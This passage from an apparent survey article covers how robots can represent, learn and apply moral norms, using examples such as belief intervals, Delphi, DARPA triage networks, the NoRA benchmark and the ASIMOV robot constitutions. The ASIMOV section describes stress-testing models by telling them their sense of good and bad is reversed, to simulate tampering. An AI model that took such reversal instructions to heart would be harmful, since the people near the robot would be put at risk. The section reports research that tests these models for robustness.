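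Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, recommend the same approach for machines, which would use a set of shortcuts to approximate the agreements that people would reach. This would help a rescue robot, which could act on a simple rule when it has two seconds and reason further when it has a minute. But the robot should not simply copy the human shortcuts, because those save people thinking, while the robot needs to save time, battery and trips to look at a victim more closely.

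### What each account tells the engineer

With the numbers above, the accounts lead to different instructions.

| Account | What the engineer has to build | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Moral grammar | A causal model that separates means from side effects | Either; both are permitted |
| Fast and slow processes | A quick reaction, a calculation and a rule for switching | Probably stops for B |
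| Values of actions and outcomes | Learned values for types of action, and a planner | Depends on its training and the weights |
| Universalisation | A simulation of a whole fleet | Stops only if robots can still reach distant victims |
| Agreement between A and B now | A model of what each would accept | Goes on to A |
| Agreement before the disaster | A model of what anyone at risk would accept | Stops for B |
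| Intentions and welfare | An estimate of the commander's reasons, and weights for each victim | Stops for B if he probably didn't know |

An engineer who only wants to predict public reactions should probably combine several accounts, since Kwon and colleagues got their best fit that way. For the robot's own decision, agreement before the disaster looks like the best starting point. A rescue service writes its instructions before anyone knows who will be A or B, and it can consult the people who live in the area. The fleet simulation can then show whether the instruction still works when every robot follows it. These moral and practical reasons for the approach would hold even if people turned out to judge such cases in some other way.

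### What the accounts leave out

None of these accounts comes with a model that works across many situations. Kwon and colleagues' model covers queues for water on a grid. Awad and colleagues' model covers 25 reasons for jumping a queue, and the researchers chose in advance which consequences to ask about. To extend either model to a collapsed building, someone would have to decide what counts as a place in the queue and what counts as a loss. People seem to decide this without help, but neither model includes a way to do so.

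The models also start from facts that a robot would have to discover. The simulated characters know where the water is, and the participants could replay each video. In the case of A and B, stopping lowers A's chance of survival by 30 percentage points, so it saves more lives only if it raises B's chance from 10% to more than 40%. If the robot can tell from its sensors only that B's chance with help is between 20% and 80%, even an engineer who has decided that the robot should save the most lives does not know whether it should stop.

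Differences between cultures are the third gap. All but one of the 49 people who judged the queueing game had grown up in the United States. Kupfer and colleagues say that the weight people give to intentions varies with culture, including with how far a society thinks people can know each other's minds. The Moral Machine survey found differences between countries in whom people would spare, but it did not test how they reached their answers. People in two countries might give B the same priority for different reasons and then disagree when the case changed. Kwon and colleagues don't know why some people universalise and others do not, and they list cross-cultural comparison as future work.

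## Putting norms into a form a machine can use and learn

A robot needs norms in a form that its software can store, look up and correct, whichever account of moral judgement its engineer prefers. "Stop for casualties" is clear enough for a human rescuer, but software also needs a record of when the norm applies, whether it requires stopping or merely allows it, and how good the evidence is that people hold the norm.

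### The logical form of a norm

Sarathy and colleagues write a norm as an implication:

C₁, …, Cₙ ⟹ D(A)

Each C is a condition on the context, and A is an action or a state. D is one of three operators: O for obligatory, F for forbidden and P for permitted. If all the conditions are true, the action has that status. A norm for the rescue robot might be:

at(disaster site), sees(casualty) ⟹ O(stop)

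In words, a robot that is at a disaster site and sees a casualty is obliged to stop.

The arrow causes trouble if the software treats it as an ordinary "if … then", which in standard logic is true whenever its first part is false. The sentence "if in a mine, it is obligatory to run people over" would then be true for a robot that is not in a mine. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* mentions that this kind of implication has unattractive properties, and suggests treating a norm as a direct relation between an action and a context. It also suggests replacing the three operators with a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed), so that the robot can store how strongly people demand something.

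### Belief intervals

Sarathy and colleagues attach two numbers to each norm to show how good the evidence for it is. The first is the share of the evidence that supports the norm. The second is what remains of 1 after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them is unknown. They illustrate this with five invented norms for a library:

- [0.9, 1]: you must be quiet. Nearly all the evidence supports this, and none opposes it.
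- [0.8, 0.95]: you may read.
- [0.9, 1]: you must not yell.
- [0, 0.3]: you must talk. No evidence supports this, 0.7 opposes it, and 0.3 is unknown.
- [0.3, 0.6]: you must not talk. Here 0.3 supports the norm, 0.4 opposes it, and 0.3 is unknown.

The fourth and fifth intervals are both 0.3 wide, although the researchers call the fourth tight and the fifth wider. The fourth lies near zero, so the robot can be fairly confident that there is no such norm, while the fifth lies near the middle.

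With a single probability, a robot might store 0.5 both when it has never heard of a norm and when it has heard equally good evidence for and against it. With an interval, it would store [0, 1] in the first case and something close to [0.5, 0.5] in the second, and it would have much to gain from asking somebody only in the first case. Neither the probability nor the interval shows how much the norm matters, because people can be certain that a trivial norm exists.

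### Combining two sources that disagree

Suppose one source, which the robot trusts at 0.6, says that a robot must stop for any casualty, and a second source, trusted at 0.5, denies it. Dempster–Shafer theory, the mathematics behind belief intervals, treats 0.6 as the chance that the first source is reliable. The other 0.4 is the chance that it is unreliable, in which case it gives no evidence for or against the norm. Dempster's rule combines the two sources as follows.

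1. Multiply the numbers for each combination.

| | Second source denies the norm (0.5) | Second source tells nothing (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **First source supports the norm (0.6)** | 0.30, contradiction | 0.30, for |
| **First source tells nothing (0.4)** | 0.20, against | 0.20, unknown |

2. Discard the contradiction, since both sources cannot be right. This leaves 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.70.
3. Divide each remaining number by 0.70, so that they add up to 1 again. The result is 0.43 for the norm, 0.29 against it and 0.29 unknown (the rounded figures add up to slightly more than 1).
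4. The interval starts at 0.43 and ends at 1 − 0.29 = 0.71.

The second step can mislead. If the robot trusted both sources at 0.99, it would discard 98% of the total as contradiction and end up with an interval of about 0.497 to 0.503. An interval that narrow implies that almost nothing is unknown, although two highly trusted sources disagree. The engineer should therefore store the size of the contradiction as well, because the interval doesn't show it. The rule also assumes that the sources are independent. Two medics, each trusted at 0.6, who both support the norm raise belief in it to 0.84, which is too high if they are repeating the same manual.

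### How the published algorithm learns

Sarathy and colleagues use a different rule to learn from people. Every norm starts with the interval [0, 1]. The algorithm takes one person's answers at a time, works out how far they support each norm, and mixes the result with what it had before:

new value = p₁ × old value + p₂ × value from this person

It does this for both ends of the interval. Suppose the old value has a weight of 0.9 and the new answer a weight of 0.1, with a clear yes counting as 1 and a clear no as 0. A first yes changes [0, 1] to [0.1, 1], and a no after that changes it to [0.09, 0.9], so each answer narrows the interval by a tenth of its current width.

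The two rules give different results when many people disagree. If 200 people accept a norm, 100 reject it, and the robot assigns each person a trust value of 0.1, Dempster's rule produces a belief of more than 0.999 that the norm exists. The 100 objectors barely change the result. Under the mixing rule, the belief stays around two thirds, provided the answers arrive in a mixed order. Dempster's rule suits reports from witnesses to a single fact, such as whether the rescue service has issued an order to stop. The mixing rule is better for measuring how much of a community accepts a norm.

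Sarathy and colleagues tested their algorithm on the yes-or-no answers from their photograph experiment. They chose six actions for the library and six for the jogging path, with four, including running, on both lists. After 30 people's answers, each action's interval had narrowed towards the share of people who had called it permissible, and the algorithm distinguished between the two places. The researchers show this in a graph but do not give a numerical measure of error.

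This is a modest success. A simple running average of the yes answers would have found the same shares, and nobody checked the intervals against people whose answers the algorithm had not seen. The algorithm also received the place and the list of actions as inputs, so it did not have to identify them itself. It does add a record of how much evidence supports each norm. In principle, it can also give a librarian or a sign more weight than a passer-by, but this test weighted every source equally.

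### Writing norms by hand

An engineer can write the norms herself instead of having the machine learn them. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 machines with some ethics built in, uses a long-standing division between top-down systems, which start from a theory, bottom-up systems, which learn, and hybrids of the two. Handwritten rules are top-down, although they need not come from a philosopher. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) proposes identifying a nursing robot's norms by consulting training materials and hospital manuals and interviewing the people involved.

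Written norms have two advantages for a robot that may have to choose between lives. They can cover events that nobody has observed, and a doctor or a lawyer can read them and object before the robot is deployed.

Errors in manuals tend to be omissions and conditions that are too broad. For example, "Stop for any casualty" may come from a manual for human responders who carry bandages, but a robot without bandages may only lose time by stopping. A manual can also record a staff habit as if it were a norm. Its authors may not have asked everybody it affects, so a rule to cut away clothing and look for wounds may not account for what some patients' communities require for modesty.

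### Inferring norms from behaviour

A robot could instead watch people and work out which norms would explain what they do. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, studied how people do this. Their example is a diner who has finished eating in a restaurant with a tray-return station. If she takes her tray back, she may be following a norm, or she may simply like to. Bayes' rule weighs the two explanations:

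P(norm | behaviour) = P(behaviour | norm) × P(norm) / P(behaviour)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer is 50% sure a norm of returning trays exists, and expects 80% of diners to return their trays if it does and 30% if it doesn't. If a diner leaves her tray, the observer's belief in the norm falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.35), or 22%. If a stranger then asks her to take it back, and strangers do that 30% of the time where the norm exists and 2% of the time where it doesn't, the belief rises to 81%. In this example, the complaint is stronger evidence than the violation because people rarely complain about behaviour that breaks no norm.

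Tan and Ong told 200 Americans this story and a similar one about littering. Participants' belief in the norm fell after a violation and rose again after a complaint, as the rule predicts. The researchers compared several models of how people connect norms, desires and actions. The best one, in which norms affect both what people want and what they do, had an average correlation of 0.94 with participants' judgements, but two others reached 0.93 and 0.91. In the tray story, a model with desires and no norms did exactly as well as the best one, so the evidence that people reason about norms separately from desires comes mainly from the littering story. Many participants were also sure of both norms before anything happened, an advantage that a robot in an unfamiliar place would not have.

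A robot that learns this way mistakes a habit for a norm when it underestimates how many people would act that way without a norm. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* describes a beach on a hot day, where many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only the queuing reflects a norm. Suppose a robot is at first 5% confident that there is a norm to eat ice cream, and assumes that 80% of people would eat one if the norm existed but only 10% otherwise. Seeing three people with cones would make it 96% confident. The paper suggests looking for three further signs of a norm, all of which are present in queuing: people act in much the same way, they give something up by doing so, and others benefit.

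Prohibitions are harder to learn from observation, because people who obey them usually leave nothing to observe. A robot could spend years among rescuers without seeing anyone drive over a casualty's legs, and it would not know whether this was strictly forbidden or nobody had needed to take that route. Complaints would reveal the prohibition, but only after someone had broken it, and they are rare in the well-behaved communities that a robot should learn from.

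Observation can also lead a robot to judge a minority by the majority's norms. In the paper's classroom example, a robot that watched the pupils would conclude that the teacher was breaking the rules. A robot at a disaster site could make the same mistake about a medic who is the only person allowed to walk through a closed area.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) extends the approach to groups of simulated agents that learn norms from one another. Each agent assumes that the others already know the norms and generally comply with them, so it does not need to estimate what everyone else believes. This assumption is risky for a fleet of new robots, since each could take the others' mistakes as evidence of a norm.

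### Teaching by instruction and correction

People can speed up this learning by telling the robot what it did wrong. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system for Baxter, a two-armed robot, that learns which objects it may handle. They point out that someone who stops a robot from picking up a mug by calling "Don't, that's Casey's!" conveys a fact about the mug, a prohibition on touching it, and a general rule about other people's belongings. A rescuer who shouts "Don't, her back may be broken!" conveys the same three kinds of information.

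The robot stores its rules in a form that people can read, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", meaning that it must not throw away anything that belongs to someone. It revises them as examples arrive:

- When a person forbids an action on some object, the robot looks for a rule that covers this case and as few permitted cases as possible. It starts with a rule that has no conditions and adds them.
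- When a person permits an action that a rule forbids, the robot narrows the rule.
- When a person states a rule outright, the robot narrows it if it clashes with earlier examples. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may only mean while they are using it.

Rules can also be uncertain. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet has an owner, the rule against throwing it away applies with a value of 0.75, and the robot obeys the rule if that value is above a threshold the user chose. The threshold has to depend on what happens if the robot is wrong. A threshold of 0.8 might be tolerable for wallets, but it would let a rescue robot drag somebody who has a 75% chance of a broken back. The system also treats every action that no rule forbids as allowed, which would be dangerous at a disaster site, where a mistake could do serious harm.

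Malle and colleagues propose a way to teach a robot before it meets anyone it could hurt. The robot starts with a set of norms from experiments and documents. In a "norm-learning game", people from the community where it will work give it a situation and a task, such as delivering medicine to a patient's room. It proposes a series of actions and they correct it. They can correct three kinds of mistake:

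- The robot has misjudged the context. The teacher names the right one and perhaps points out what distinguishes it.
- It is missing a norm. The teacher adds it, for instance that the robot needs the chief physician's permission to pick up pain medication.
- It gives a norm the wrong strength. The teacher says which of two actions matters more, such as announcing itself before it enters through an open door.

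Because nothing in the game is real, the robot can propose a terrible action and learn that it is forbidden, which it would seldom learn by observation alone. Malle and colleagues planned to start with text and then move to virtual reality. In 2020 they wrote that a full test was still to come.

Teaching can introduce its own errors. The robot may store one nurse's preference as a norm of the whole hospital. It will miss a rare norm if no teacher thinks of the situation where it applies, and if most of the teachers come from one group, it will learn that group's norms. Some people may also teach the robot badly on purpose. The game offers a partial remedy, because the robot can point out where its teachers contradicted each other and ask them to clarify.

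### Learning from crowd judgements: the Delphi experiment

Delphi is a language model that researchers, mainly at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, trained to predict moral judgements. They released it with a preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), and published the full results four years later. A user types a short description of an action, and Delphi produces a verdict such as "it's okay" or "it's rude". The team trained it on 1.7 million judgements assembled from four existing collections of crowd workers' answers.

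Delphi's strength is that it adjusts to context without anyone having to list the conditions. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi answered "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. On examples not used in its training, Delphi matched people's judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023.

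That comparison favours Delphi, which was trained on the same kind of question, while GPT-4 was given no examples. An older model, GPT-3, improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when given a few. Delphi's 92.8% still means that about one verdict in fourteen differs from what people say, which a hospital would not accept from a robot that hands out medicine.

Delphi's failures matter more than its average performance. Jiang and colleagues gave it 8,094 statements that a certain group of people has a certain human right. It rejected 1.3% of all the statements, but about 6% of those concerning groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", it rejected 0.2% overall. Delphi's answers may therefore have reflected how the world treats poor people instead of how it ought to treat them, a confusion that a robot sorting casualties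 must avoid.

Delphi also called it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive. The crowd workers behind its data were mostly educated, white Americans, so their habits and norms became its default for everyone else. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers that visitors to the public website soon found. It also reports that Delphi called it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children.

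Some critics think the training data were unsuitable from the start. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi's verdict is "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon. Delphi gives medical advice, religious rules and moral judgements in the same few words. A care robot has to tell them apart, because it might warn a patient about the milk but shouldn't enforce a religious rule about coffee. The critics also doubt that anyone could say what a representative sample of moral situations would contain.

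Labels that record only the majority's view also omit how many people disagreed. A model trained on them learns the same thing whether 51% or 99% of people call an action wrong. A belief interval would preserve the difference.

Jiang and colleagues tried to fix Delphi by adding rules. One version combines its verdicts with ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". It breaks a description into parts, collects a verdict on each part from Delphi and from the principles, discards verdicts that contradict the others, and takes a majority vote among the rest. This makes it easier to trace a decision to its sources. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on a set of difficult, morally charged questions but fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

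Researchers who began with crowd judgements later added written principles, and *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, which starts from written norms, recommends adding learning. A combination seems best for a rescue robot. The rescue service can write down the few norms that must never depend on what the robot happened to observe, and the robot can learn local customs through teaching and observation.

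### What remains hard

Malle and colleagues handle exceptions to norms by splitting a context into variants. A nursing robot should be quiet in a patient's room, but it should answer if the patient asks a question and announce itself if it is bringing medication. A room with ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 possible variants, and one with twenty has more than a million, far too many for teachers to go through. Delphi doesn't need a list of variants, but it can get the exceptions wrong. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi's developers found that it struggled with actions that may be illegal. Their example covers two situations an ambulance robot would face: being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, but people might overlook it in an emergency.

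Norms also change, and the robot has to forget old ones at the right speed. In the mixing rule above, if each new answer has a weight of 0.1, the robot's confidence in a norm would fall from 100% to below 50% after seven people in a row rejected it. That is useful if the hospital has just changed its policy, but seven people answering in bad faith could lower its confidence just as much. With a weight of 0.01 it would take 69 people, and the robot might follow the old policy for months. Delphi keeps the norms it learned from crowd workers until somebody collects new judgements and retrains it.

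Emergencies are the hardest case because there is little behaviour to learn from. Few people have watched a robot choose between two trapped victims, and Delphi's data describe everyday life. The belief interval for such a norm should therefore be close to [0, 1]. When the interval is that wide, the robot can ask a person, or fall back on its commander's instructions if the radio link is down. Rescuers could rehearse such cases with the robot in a simulation, although their judgements in a calm room may differ from those they make after a real disaster. The service can also ask survivors and rescuers after an emergency what the robot should have done. But one earthquake will yield only a handful of such judgements, and they may not fit the next one, where buildings will collapse differently.

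## Recognising from sensor data which norms apply

A robot that has learned a norm still has to detect situations where the norm applies. *VASO* (2026), which describes a way of checking robots' skills against formal rules, includes a rule requiring a ground robot to stop at the next step whenever it observes a person. If the robot's camera misses someone, the robot could run them over without breaking this rule, because the rule applies only when the robot observes a person.

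A rescue robot that should stop for anyone who is dying has to judge a person's condition as well as detect their presence. It must do this using signs such as patches of blood and whether the chest seems to be moving, which dust can obscure. Engineers have tried two main approaches. In one, medical experts write down how visible signs relate to a casualty's condition. In the other, a large neural network trained on pictures and text interprets the camera images.

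### The casualty-assessment robots

DARPA, the American military's research agency, runs the Triage Challenge, in which teams send robots into staged disasters to find casualties and assess them without touching them. The casualties are volunteers and medical manikins. Some lie under debris or inside vehicles, and fog, dust and noise interfere with the sensors. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes the system used by Team Chiron, which came fourth out of 11 in the first round.

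The team had three four-legged Spot robots and two drones. The drones searched from above with ordinary and thermal cameras and looked for bleeding. The Spots went closer with several kinds of camera, a microphone, radar and lidar, which measures distances with a laser. Separate programs estimated nine findings for each casualty: severe bleeding, breathing difficulty, injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs, and whether the eyes, speech and movement were normal.

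Each program worked alone, so one might report an amputated leg while another, with its view blocked, reported nothing about bleeding. The team connected them with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Every finding has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for each combination of its causes. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any complete description of a casualty:

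P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

Engineers would normally estimate these tables from records, but the team found no suitable public data on mass casualty incidents. They instead interviewed three experts, each with more than ten years of field experience in emergency medicine, turned their statements into numbers, and asked them to correct the draft. The team translated "A lower extremity amputation almost always causes severe hemorrhage" into a probability between 0.8 and 0.95, and gave moderate associations 0.4 to 0.6. They set the chance that a casualty with a head wound has closed eyes at 0.7, which falls between those two ranges and reflects the judgement that went into the tables.

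The network can also infer causes from effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of casualties have head wounds, and that 70% of those casualties and 20% of the others have their eyes closed. Among 100 casualties, 14 have a head wound and closed eyes (20 × 0.7), and 16 have closed eyes without a head wound (80 × 0.2). If the robot sees closed eyes but cannot see the back of the head, the chance of a head wound rises from 20% to 14/30, or 47%. When a sensor fails, the network averages over that sensor's possible readings and uses the other sensors' data.

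The network has less protection against a working sensor that gives a wrong reading. The programs came from different groups and did not report how confident they were, so the network treated every answer as certain, which would include a false "no severe bleeding".

### What the network added in the field

The team reported on two scenarios, a battlefield with 11 casualties and an ambushed convoy with nine. It left out a third, an aeroplane crash, because of a hardware failure.

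| | Programs alone | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Findings the robots reported, out of 180 | 55 | 171 |
| Correct findings | 25 | 96 |
| Severe bleeding: correct / reported | 6 / 12 | 12 / 19 |
| Breathing difficulty: correct / reported | 5 / 6 | 16 / 19 |
| Head injury: correct / reported | 0 / 0 | 15 / 19 |
| Points, battlefield (out of 132) | 25 | 61 |
| Points, convoy (out of 108) | 16 | 45 |

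Correct findings rose from 14% to 53% of the total, mostly because the robots reported about three times as many findings. The share of reported findings that were correct rose much less, from just under half to 56%. The robots missed one of the convoy casualties entirely, a failure that reasoning about symptoms cannot fix.

The head injury results need particular caution. No program produced any data about anyone's head, so the network inferred all 19 answers from other signs and from the experts' general expectations. If most of the casualties had no head wound, answering "no wound" every time might have done as well. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) compares the network with choosing answers at random, which is an easier standard to beat. The contest also scored both wrong and missing answers as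 zero, so guessing could raise a system's score but never lower it.

The network got seven of its 19 answers about severe bleeding wrong. The published tables do not show how many of these errors were missed bleeding and how many were false alarms. A medic would want to know, because a casualty may die if bleeding is missed, while a false alarm usually wastes a few minutes.

### How sure the robot should be before it stops

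Suppose 10% of casualties are critical, and a sensor flags 80% of those and 15% of the rest as critical. Out of 1,000 casualties, it flags 80 of the 100 who are critical and 135 of the 900 who are not. A flagged casualty therefore has a 37% chance (80 / 215) of being critical.

A second sensor with the same error rates would also flag 64 of the 80 and about 20 of the 135, so a casualty flagged by both would have a 76% chance of being critical. This assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. Two programs that use the same dusty camera image may well be wrong together, and if the second always repeated the first, the chance after two flags would still be 37%. The chance also depends on the share of casualties who are critical. If that share were 40%, as might happen near an explosion, the chance after a single flag would be 78%.

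None of these percentages tells the robot whether to stop. For that it needs to compare the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the casualty is critical, and suppose that missing a critical casualty is 20 times as bad as a wasted stop. Driving on has an expected cost of 20 × p, and stopping has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p). Stopping is better when

20p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/21, or about 4.8%.

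A casualty with one flag is well above this threshold. A casualty the robot has been unable to scan still has a 10% chance of being critical, which is also well above it, so the robot should not drive past just because a sensor failed. A casualty who has been scanned and not flagged has a 2.5% chance, which is below the threshold, so the robot drives on.

Changing the ratio changes whom the robot stops for, even though the sensors and the casualties stay the same.

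| A miss is this many times as bad as a wasted stop | Stop above | No flag (2.5%) | One flag (37%) | Two flags (76%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Drives on | Drives on | Stops |
| 20 | 4.8% | Drives on | Stops | Stops |
| 50 | 2.0% | Stops | Stops | Stops |

With one sensor and a ratio of 20, the robot stops for 215 of the 1,000 casualties and passes 20 who are critical. With a ratio of 50, it stops for everyone, which finds those 20 but adds 765 wasted stops. Whether finding them justifies the extra stops is a moral question, because other casualties wait during each stop. No one can answer it by measuring the sensor. But the choice may appear in the software only as a detection threshold of 0.05, which an engineer might adjust because the robot seems to stop too often.

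The contest's scoring also involved such a choice. A team earned four points for a correct answer about severe bleeding in the first half of the run, two for a correct answer later, and none for a wrong answer, so a missed haemorrhage scored the same as a false alarm. Simple scoring suits a competition, but a team that tuned its software to win would be using the first row of the table.

Whoever makes the triage decision, the rescue service should choose the ratio and write it down in words that doctors and the public can challenge, for example "we accept up to 20 wasted stops to avoid missing one critical casualty". The service would also have to say when the ratio changes, since a wasted stop does much more harm when the robot has thirty casualties left to check than when it has one.

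### Vision-language models and the NoRA benchmark

The triage network handles only the nine findings its designers chose. It has no variable for a medic who is already treating the casualty, or for a mother who refuses to leave her child. A vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, can describe almost any scene and suggest what to do. Many robots now use one to interpret their surroundings and plan. Such a model estimates the facts and determines which norms apply in a single step, so a wrong answer may come from an error about the facts or about the norms.

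In *NORA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well these models find a reasonable next action in first-person videos of daily life. They thought multiple-choice tests such as EgoNormia were too easy in one respect, because they supply options that a robot would have to come up with itself. They also found that people often disagreed with EgoNormia's official answers, some of which overlooked an immediate danger in favour of tidying up later.

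The benchmark has 1,420 clips. Researchers annotated 190 of them by hand, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each, and a language model annotated the rest. For each clip, the annotator watches about five seconds of video and writes down the visible facts, then the reasons those facts provide, then the actions those reasons support. This order is meant to stop people from picking an action and justifying it afterwards. On average, a clip has seven facts, five reasons and three acceptable actions. When two people annotated the same 20 clips, their agreement was 0.91 for reasons and 0.81 for possible actions, but 0.61 for the action they would choose.

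The model's answer receives three scores between 0 and 1: how well its actions match the annotators' (A), how well its facts match theirs (F), and whether it connects the right facts and reasons to each action (S). The overall score for a clip is their geometric mean, (A × F × S)^(1/3), which is low if any of the three is low.

Of the 12 models tested, GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 0.385, and a version of Google's Gemma 4 had the lowest, 0.317. GPT-5.4 reached 0.553 when it received the annotators' instructions. Most models did best on facts and worst on actions.

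In one clip, the person wearing the camera has picked up a shuttlecock and is holding it out to a player nearby. The model Qwen3-VL-8B predicted a serve across the net, based on how rallies usually go. In another clip, a person is mowing a lawn, and the annotators' answer is to continue along the current strip. GPT-5.2 gave the right answer but missed some of the facts that supported it. A rescue robot could make the same kinds of mistake if it recognised "disaster site" and did what rescuers generally do, without noticing that the medic in front of it was holding up a hand.

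A score of 0.385 doesn't mean that a model behaves reasonably 38.5% of the time. Li and colleagues had three people name one action for each of 30 clips, and their answers scored only 0.257 against the annotators' actions, while the models scored between 0.28 and 0.39 when asked simply for a next action. The researchers stress that the comparison is unfair because the people saw moving video instead of still frames, gave short answers, and did not always know the activity. But it does show that a sensible person can score badly.

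Good and bad answers can also get similar scores. To check their scoring method, the researchers kept the correct facts for each clip but replaced the actions and reasons with ones from other clips. These mismatched answers scored 0.477 overall, higher than any of the 12 models, and their actions alone scored 0.22, compared with 0.26 to 0.37 for the models. A builder can use the benchmark to compare models and find where they go wrong, but not to judge whether any of them is good enough. Its clips also show ordinary life, and none involves a choice between two casualties.

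### Written constitutions for robots

Google DeepMind has tried to improve such models by giving them written rules. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions &amp; Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use "constitution" for a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers place at the start of the model's instructions. Asimov's Three Laws would be a very short one. The researchers generated much longer ones automatically:

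1. They took a photograph of an ordinary home or office and had a model suggest a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw. An image generator then made the change.
2. The model wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot and wrong for a butler.
3. It wrote rules that would prevent the bad outcomes, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
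4. A program merged thousands of rules, leaving out those that repeated or contradicted others.
5. To amend a rule, a model invented a case in which following it would go wrong and rewrote it to cover that case, then repeated the process. Asimov's First Law would forbid life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, so the amended law speaks of minimising harm.

The ASIMOV benchmark tests the constitutions on the altered pictures, situations based on injury reports from American hospitals, and moral dilemmas. The model has to answer whether an instruction is undesirable, or whether it violates the constitution, and the score is how often its answers match those of human judges. Guessing would score about 50%.

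| Constitution given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Normal | Told to swap good and bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average in the last row. In normal use, the best-scoring constitution added only about four points, and the unamended list of 32 rules scored lower than using no rules. Constitutions helped much more when the researchers told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed, to simulate tampering. Part of that gain comes from the set-up, because the same message told the model to obey its constitution strictly, and the model without a constitution had nothing to obey.

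The best constitution is also about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues argue for written rules because people can read and change them, but few people would read or change a document that long. They point to a shorter constitution of about 17,000 characters, which averaged 81.7%.

The rules still need interpreting, whether they are long or short. In a live demonstration, a model with a constitution correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, citing its rule against harming living things. It also objected to slicing a banana and cutting an egg, because it classed the banana as a fragile item and the egg as a living thing. The researchers count the objection to the banana as a failure of common sense, but not the objection to the egg, since people disagree about eating animals. They conclude that no constitution can cover every case.

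### The latest scores and the makers' claims

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues extended the benchmark in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). Their version, ASIMOV-2.0, adds videos of developing dangers and tests whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much it can lift. The paper found a gap between how models handle danger described in text and danger they have to see. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every major model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke a robot's physical limits at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's body, the physics and the images together. All three models now have successors, so the figure describes 2025.

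In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models for controlling robots, together with another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, the benchmark tests whether a model refuses tasks that break operating limits, triggers a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, holds back tasks the robot probably cannot do, and asks a human when the scene or the instruction is unclear. The last test is new and important for judgement calls, because a robot that recognises its own uncertainty can hand the choice to a human while there is still time.

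Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls the family's planning model the company's safest robotics model to date at following safety constraints and detecting people nearby. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it stopped a humanoid robot when a person was near and resumed work once the area was clear. These are the maker's own evaluations. The announcement's text gives a figure of 91.3% for the model's accuracy at identifying the right moment in a video, but it describes the safety results as "significant gains" and gives no failure rate.

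A factory robot should stop whenever a person is near, but a rescue robot that did the same would never reach a casualty. Because the same sensor reading calls for opposite actions in the two places, a good score for detecting people is weak evidence that a model can identify which norm applies.

In the model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind forbids the use of its robotics models in safety-critical applications, such as healthcare and transportation. This rules out using the model in the care robot with the morphine or the car with the boy in front of it.

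Independent benchmarks have begun to appear for vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) covers 13 hazard categories and argues that earlier tests reduced safety to occasional collisions or a check at the end of the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores safety separately from task success, but its simulated scenes contain no people.

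### Can a model that predicts likely text judge morally?

Vision-language models learn largely by predicting what comes next in text written by people. Some researchers think this gives the models a real understanding of morality, while others think it only lets them imitate people who have that understanding.

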